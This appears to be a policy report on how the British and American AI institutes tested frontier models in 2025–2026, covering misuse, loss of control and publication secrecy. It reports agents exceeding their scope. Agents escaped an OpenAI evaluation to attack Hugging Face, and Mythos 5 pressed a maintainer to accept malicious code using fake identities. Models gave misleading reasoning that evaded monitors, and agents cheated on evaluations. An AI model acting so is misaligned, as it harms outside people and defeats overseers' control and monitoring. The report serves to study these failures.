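In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

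The two models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November of that year. AISI warned against projecting this way because, when it collected its results, no open model had yet matched the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two models are also a small basis for a trend. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may have been slightly shorter.

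### Chemistry and biology

The institute publishes far less detail about its weapons results because it withholds much of this work. On its question sets, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. UK AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry, though a model can beat the experts' scores and still get many answers wrong. The institute also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed, and it reports considerable progress on both.

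Written tests of this kind lose their value as models improve. In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. An average over all tasks can therefore hide how much models have improved on the difficult ones, so testers need to report those results separately.

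Scores for models alone also don't show how people with a model compare with people without one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four benchmarks, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

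The novices did all of this work on computers, so it does not show what they could do in a laboratory. The models often did better on their own than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices lacked the skill to use them fully. A more practised user might get more out of them. The study was done outside government, so some parts of a weapons test can be done without the state's secret knowledge.

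### DualChem

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI and the American centre released in October 2026, contains 600 realistic questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but whose answers might also help a criminal. They cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis methods. Most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. Experts chose DualChem's questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

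Scale tested roughly 30 models, and their refusals are more worrying than their scores. Researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and less often when the reverse was true. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". The models' ratings of how severe a question's dual-use risk was also differed significantly from the experts' ratings. A safeguard that relies on a model's own risk assessment is therefore likely to fail in the unclear cases that DualChem covers.

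Sehwag said the team wanted to know how much a novice gains from a model. The published figures don't show this, because they measure how well models perform, not how people perform with and without one. The figures also come from Scale, the company that built the test. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

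The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's partnership with the centre began in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, so this new misuse testing started before Lutnick changed the mandate.

### Crime

The British criminal misuse team deals with offences that need a different kind of test. A fraudster needs to deceive many people with little effort, which takes no rare knowledge, so a model may help him most by letting him run a thousand conversations at once. Comparing one novice who has a model with one who doesn't would miss much of that danger. However, banks and the police record enough real fraud cases for researchers to check their predictions against, which nobody can do for biological attacks because they are very rare.

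The team's early work included testing whether models would help with embezzlement. In June 2026 UK AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. It covers five languages, in both text and speech. The institute lists it under human influence, but it is also relevant to fraud, such as the deepfake bank fraud that Kyle described in Munich. A model that admits to being AI by default may still deny it if a criminal tells it to, so a full test of fraud would have to include such instructions.

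### American assessments of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the American centre published an assessment comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

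The results on security were starker. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. These are useful warnings for any company choosing a model. Lutnick concluded more broadly that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the tests covered only one Chinese developer, so they don't support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

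Later reports were more favourable to Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI still put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. The finding is more credible because CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and so could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

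The July report on GLM-5.2 was mixed too. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the finished work could do. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

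CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters on, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters because that is how someone running a private copy would use them. The comparison fairly reflects what each user encounters, but it can't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. The centre also noted that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, so GLM-5.2 is easier to misuse than these results suggest.

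British and American testers both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. They used different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The American results also put the danger from Chinese models in perspective, because American models scored higher. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 reached 41% and Mythos Preview reached 57%. However, Mythos Preview's developer could still restrict who used it.

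### Chinese state narratives

The DeepSeek assessment also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the testers used a set of "politically sensitive questions", and DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as the American ones. iHLS, a security news site, reports that there were 190 questions. The ratio alone does not show how often either group gave such answers.

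In December 2025 CAISI published similar results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The centre had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report. On the expanded set, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested.

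This is a test of political bias, similar in method to the CV tests for racial bias in hiring. It doesn't require anyone to misuse or attack the model. Lutnick's mandate allows it because the suspected influence comes from an adversary. The mandate does not require the centre to test whether American models repeat the American government's positions, though a Brazilian or Indian buyer might want to know about both kinds of influence.

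There is a reasonable case for treating the subject as a security matter, because the Chinese state can pressure Chinese developers, and a model that millions of people consult could spread the state's version of events without their noticing. But Kimi's scores fit censorship at home better than a campaign aimed at foreigners. If Moonshot had wanted to influence readers abroad, the scores in Spanish and Arabic should have been higher. Chinese training data might also produce the same pattern without any instruction from the state.

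The testers also have to decide which statements are misleading. It is easier to check whether an event took place than to establish who deserves the blame for a border dispute. The American centre has to settle at least some such questions to produce a score, although Kyle thought scientists should stay out of them. Its summary of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its full report on GLM-5.2, both from 2026, give no results for state narratives. The centre may have dropped the test or not published the results.

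### Deeper, broader or more selective

Testing for cyberattacks has clearly become deeper. Two years before the Mythos evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, so testers would have learned little from a 32-step attack. AISI built harder tests as the models became too capable for the old ones, and it would have had to do so whatever it was called. Public evidence suggests that testing for chemical and biological weapons has also become deeper, but there is too little of it to show how far the government's own testing has advanced.

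The case that testing became broader is stronger in Britain, where Kyle added crime. In the United States, testing already covered a wide range of subjects before the mandate changed. The Biden-era institute set up a taskforce on national security testing in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Lutnick gave fewer examples of "demonstrable risks". The taskforce survived and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, so the centre gained partners more clearly than it gained subjects. Its main new subject is measuring foreign political narratives.

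The American centre has become more selective about which test results it publishes. Its assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all start from the model's Chinese origin and use American models mainly for comparison. The centre's agreements also provide for testing American models before release, so the published reports may not reflect how its staff spend their time. But if the centre chose models by how much damage they could do, the ExploitBench scores suggest that it would start with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI has published its results on both of these models and on the Chinese ones.

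## Testing for loss of control under a security mandate

Misuse tests start with a person who wants harmful help from a model, but loss of control involves no such person, and the system may be acting against the wishes of the people in charge. Security officials usually start by asking who might attack and why, so a security institute could reasonably leave loss of control to others. Whether it should do so became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, first in tests run by companies and then in one run by the British institute.

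### Whether a security threat needs an attacker

Kyle thought it did not. He kept human control among the institute's subjects, and in Munich he predicted "novel risks" from systems that complete tasks with little human instruction. The best argument for his view is that a company with an intruder in its network has to close the same gaps whether or not a criminal directed the software. Security engineers also know how to deal with insiders, meaning staff who use legitimate access against their employer, and an AI agent that holds a company's passwords is in much the same position. The engineers limit access in advance, watch for unusual activity and plan for some defences to fail, none of which requires knowing what the insider wants.

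The argument for leaving loss of control to others is that security services lack the expertise to fix it. Intelligence agencies can find out what a hostile state is planning, and courts can punish a fraudster. But if a model harms people because of how its developer trained it, someone has to change the training, and security services have no special knowledge of that. Lin and colleagues define security by intent, which would exclude most such cases. A very broad definition also gives officials little guidance, because if any severe harm counts as a security risk, they are choosing subjects by severity alone.

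The American centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves little room for work on loss of control. Lutnick had a reasonable case for this focus in 2025. Even AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes deception by an agent in pursuit of its goal as "largely theoretical" until recently, and an office with $10 million a year could have spent all of it on dangers that never appeared. But the focus delays work on a risk where starting late may be especially dangerous, because people who have lost control of a system may be unable to correct it.

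### What a model can do and what it will do

Testers need to know whether a model could escape control and whether it would try. They can measure its capability to escape much as they measure hacking skill. Whether it would try is a question of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have given it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls alignment tests "still nascent".

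The clearest capability trend is in self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running. In its Frontier AI Trends report of December 2025, the British institute reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These laboratory tests do not show that a model could keep copies running on the open internet while people tried to remove them, or that it would attempt this without being told to.

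The institute kept adding tests for loss of control after Kyle renamed it. Within three months of his speech, AISI released RepliBench, a set of self-replication tasks. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the sandbox, or isolated computing environment, in which testers run them. It has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test.

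A high score shows that a model can do a task. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may simply have recognised that it was being tested. Real incidents are therefore valuable evidence, and there were several in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

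METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

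"Misuse" is the worst description of this case. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. "Security breach" correctly describes what happened to the victim but doesn't identify the cause. "Accident" fits in that nobody intended the attack and OpenAI's containment failed. But an accident usually involves a system that fails at its task, like a self-driving car that crashes in a downpour, and these agents were competent and coordinated.

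Temporary loss of control best describes the cause of the security breach. OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after their attack on Hugging Face had ended, so its staff could not have corrected them during the attack, though they could act once they knew. This was far from the permanent loss of control that Kyle called catastrophic.

Other incidents from the same month show how much the label depends on how the testers set up the evaluations. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations built by a single partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's systems were connected to the internet by mistake.

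| Agents | What the testers had arranged | Did agents break out? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 11–13 July | A contained internal evaluation | Yes | Temporary loss of control, leading to a breach |
| Anthropic's, disclosed in late July | A supposed simulation, with internet access by mistake | They had no need to | Mainly an accident of set-up, leading to breaches |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at the British institute, 25–28 July | Open internet access, allowed on purpose | No | Partial loss of control, with attempted breaches |

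*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) uses a different label, "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not intend. The label fits OpenAI's agents and those at the British institute well, but it does not help a government decide which office should deal with them.

Both British mandates called for testing this behaviour beforehand, since loss of control was on the 2023 list and Kyle kept it there. The Biden-era American institute could have run such a test under "potential and emerging risks", though its strategic vision didn't name loss of control as directly. Under Lutnick's instructions, the centre should have tested whether the agents could break into a company. Its staff could also have tested whether agents would do so unasked, since he gave cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples. Before July 2026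 they would have had few public cases to show that this risk was demonstrable, but they now have several.

A broader American mandate might still not have prevented the attack. The agents escaped from OpenAI's own evaluation, and the institutes' agreements give the institutes access to models but no control over how a company runs its experiments. AISI has since acknowledged that capable agents can cause harm in internal research settings, as can people who misuse publicly available models.

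### The British institute's own incident

The wider British mandate did not prevent a similar failure at the institute itself. Agents there began to act against real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI made a security disclosure. AISI later compared its own case with that disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. To measure what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker, testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed open internet access. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data transfers. Within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

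Nineteen actions, spread over 10 runs, fell outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

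Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages, accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

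The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, which may have encouraged agents to look for others. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed to complete the task. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because the institute was not sure that models with alignment training needed one. Scientific American notes that the agents never broke out of the institute's sandboxes.

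The institute found this behaviour through general network monitoring during a misuse test. None of its tests for loss of control had predicted it. This weakens any claim that including loss of control in the mandate is enough, but it is also a good argument for studying misuse and loss of control in the same organisation. Misuse tests turn the filters off and give the agent a hard target, and under those conditions it may exceed its instructions. Colleagues who study why agents do this can warn the people running the tests.

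AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. In a later cyber test of two OpenAI models, it turned the internet off, but a set-up error again gave the models more access than the researchers intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

### Why Mythos 5 went ahead

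Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated tools instead of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

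After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. When the investigators also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but any attack after an explicit prohibition is worrying.

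In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human developers who use such assistants have the same file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All of these errors favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasoned towards the conclusion that its plan was acceptable instead of weighing the evidence.

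Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which the investigators thought might have done better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. Mythos 5 looks more unusual in Anthropic's own analysis. In replays from one point in the transcript, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

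The tests' starting points may explain some of the difference. The British researchers gave each model an attack plan that was about to be carried out, so they measured whether the model would abandon it. A model that fails this test might still rarely start an attack on its own.

The findings also complicate oversight. Many developers rely on monitors, often other AI models, that read an agent's reasoning and flag suspicious plans. If the reasoning gives a false but innocent-sounding explanation, the monitor may not flag the plan. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. Testers also cannot rely on asking a model what it would do, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and then did the opposite.

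### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The institute next based a test of a new model on the July incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which the institute ran on OpenAI's model before release. Language models simulated the whole scenario so that no action could reach a real target. The testers again switched off the cyber filters. They gave Astra a hacking exercise and checked whether it would attack software outside the exercise.

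Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic.

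OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

Both results can be true. Ordinary coding work rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, so a model can improve on average while getting worse in uncommon situations. The British figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as inclination. If Astra and Sol were equally inclined to attack, the more capable model would still complete more attacks. Counting all attempts, including unsuccessful ones, would help separate skill from inclination.

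Both organisations warn that models may recognise a test. A model that does might attack more readily because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had dismissed real people as simulated.

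The institute built this test from failures that had already occurred, and it called finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. Even an institute free to study theoretical dangers may therefore test mainly for demonstrated ones.

### Cheating and the American centre

The American centre has published less on the subject, but its page on NIST's website features a research post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing the task as the testers intended. NIST introduces the subject by explaining that evaluations are used to assess and compare how models perform. In that context, cheating is a measurement problem because it makes scores misleading.

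Cheating on an evaluation is also mild evidence about control, because the agent has pursued the score in a way its testers did not want. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, describes a much more serious version of this behaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. American staff can therefore study a small part of loss of control as measurement science, without any instruction to study loss of control itself.

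NIST is also working on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that such monitoring matters more than pre-release testing for keeping AI under control. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before it let agents based on Mythos Preview work widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A short review is unlikely to reveal what an agent will do over weeks of work.

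None of this is a published American test of whether an American model would act against its operators. The centre may have run such tests privately, since its agreements cover unreleased models and Christiano, its head of AI safety, has long worked on alignment. But Lutnick told it to search for covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, which excludes the models in the July incidents because they were all American.

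### Whether the institutes have retreated

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe a "verification retreat". As institutional evidence, they note that Britain renamed its institute, CAISI replaced the American one, and the titles of the international summits changed from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". They accept that each change had its own cause, but see in all of them a move away from treating catastrophic-risk testing as the main public purpose of these bodies. They also say that AISI's behavioural testing has grown.

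This is mostly right about official language up to early 2026, but wrong about British work. By a rough count of the titles and summaries on AISI's list of posts, at most three of the 25 posts from before the renaming mainly concern autonomy, alignment or loss of control, compared with about 18 of the 72 from then until late October 2026. Posts are a poor measure of effort, and several of the later ones deal with the July incident and its consequences, but they do not suggest that the institute is abandoning the subject.

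The institute also pays others to work on remedies. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects funded by the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as intended. New partners had brought total funding to £27 million, some of which comes from them rather than the institute. The total is nearly 60 times what DSIT spent on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, to which Kyle had referred questions about bias.

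The claim of a retreat is stronger for the United States. Lutnick removed the institute's commitment to long-term safety challenges and put nothing comparable in its place. The centre's published reports are mainly about what Chinese models can do.

Seth and Sankarapu make a better argument about the limits of testing. A model that hides an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had the aim, so no amount of good behaviour can prove that a hidden aim is absent. They think ordinary tests are enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular capability. If they are right, Kyle excluded bias, which the institute's usual methods could measure, and kept loss of control, which those methods cannot rule out. That choice is defensible only if the institute also develops better methods.

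One possible method is to examine the model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity to estimate, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe may respond to something other than deception, and that nobody has shown these methods to be reliable enough for the largest models. They therefore propose a voluntary trial in which testers combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence.

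Such work requires access to a model's weights and internal activity, which outside testers rarely have. The institute has worked on methods of this kind since at least July 2025, under the name "white box control". But Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether alignment training had caused the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. They wrote that finding out would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

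## Who sees the results and who can overrule the testers

The British investigators could not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour because they lacked information that only Anthropic had. Voters depend on the institutes in much the same way. In 2023 the British government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" without defining public accountability, which can usefully mean four things:

- **Publication:** outsiders can read enough of the results to judge them.
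- **Legislative scrutiny:** elected representatives can question the people in charge and change the rules.
- **Independence:** neither ministers nor companies can suppress or alter a finding.
- **Power to act:** someone can do something about a bad result.

A government can have an office publish all its test results without giving it the power to delay a release. It can also let a security agency block a dangerous model without telling the public why.

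### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer networks, but its third section creates a new route for testing AI models. Trump gave three departments 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, Defense (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency).

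Their first job was to develop a classified benchmarking process. Officials use it to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, and several other officials.

Their second job was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

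1. Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Trump also wrote that the section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

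The order does not name the American centre. The three departments only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency. The classified process also covers less than the centre's mandate, since it measures cyber capabilities and leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Trump's order does not require them to tell Congress or the public anything. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to the classified process. It also warned that the voluntary process could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

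The same analysts noted that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not provided for public transparency either, so the order added to secrecy about American models that began under Biden.

### What the American centre publishes

According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The order itself does not contain this instruction, and the first account of it relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but in her published comments she neither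 confirmed nor denied the instruction.

It was the second intervention in a month. On 5 May the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources later said White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished the order.

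The centre's main published assessments show what the halt could have affected.

| Published | Models assessed | Developers' country |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model, in two joint tests with Britain | United States |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| *June 2026* | *Officials order the halt* | |
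| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, jointly with Britain | China |

The GLM-5.2 assessment came after the halt. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and the centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Publication came more than five weeks after the Journal's report.

The halt did not stop the centre from publishing reports on at least two Chinese models. No public document sets out an exemption for them, but Trump's AI Action Plan is a likely reason for one. The plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST explained when it released the DeepSeek results, and officials may have thought that this instruction still applied. Or they may have approved the two reports individually. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had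 stopped publishing its research, and late that month NIST still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news on the centre's page. Any exemption may have lapsed, or the centre may have had nothing else ready.

The halt also did not stop every result from reaching the public through partners, since Scale AI published the DualChem chemistry results in October.

The centre had published no major assessment devoted to an American model since 2024, so the halt changed less than it appears to. Readers mainly lost the chance that the centre would resume publishing such assessments, at a time when American models had become much better at attacking networks.

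The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations, which makes the loss look much greater. The public record does not support this. The table lists five assessments from before the halt, and counting each of the seven models in the DeepSeek comparison separately would bring the total only to 11. The table leaves out minor work, but the figure more plausibly counts completed evaluations, most of them done privately under the centre's agreements with developers.

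### The secret framework

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders had no way to check what that meant.

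Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It made its request in August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

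- The framework itself takes up seven pages and carries the date 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May, includes discussion of the government's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 cybersecurity law, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and protections for legal advice and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

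The list alone shows that officials had begun clearing partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. This fits the account of Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, who wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the process had run for its first eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines.

### What the British institute publishes

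The British government promised in 2023 to share the institute's findings with the public, among others. In Munich in 2025, however, Kyle promised test results only to allies, whichever country the models came from.

The institute has since been more open than Kyle suggested. In 2026 it published results on Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, on American models such as Mythos Preview and Astra, and on its own agents' attempts to attack outsiders.

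British ministers still haven't given the institute a clear duty to publish. Readers can check the reports it releases but can't tell how many results it has withheld, or whether those are more alarming. Britain does much better than the United States on publication, but only because the institute and its ministers choose to publish.

### Questions from legislators

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, questioned the American halt in a letter dated 26 June 2026. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, to let the centre continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His letter came two months before the August date that the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions about the halt.

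Budd argued that published findings help American researchers and companies compete, not that voters had a right to the results. He praised the centre for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He also supported a role for the NSA and wanted the two bodies to work together. His request was polite and set no deadline. Within three weeks the centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment, the kind of report he had praised, but nothing shows that his letter caused it.

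He also thought the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models count as covered. The administration had written the disclosure rules so loosely that a senator could read the order differently.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones through a "black-box" process, and they wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

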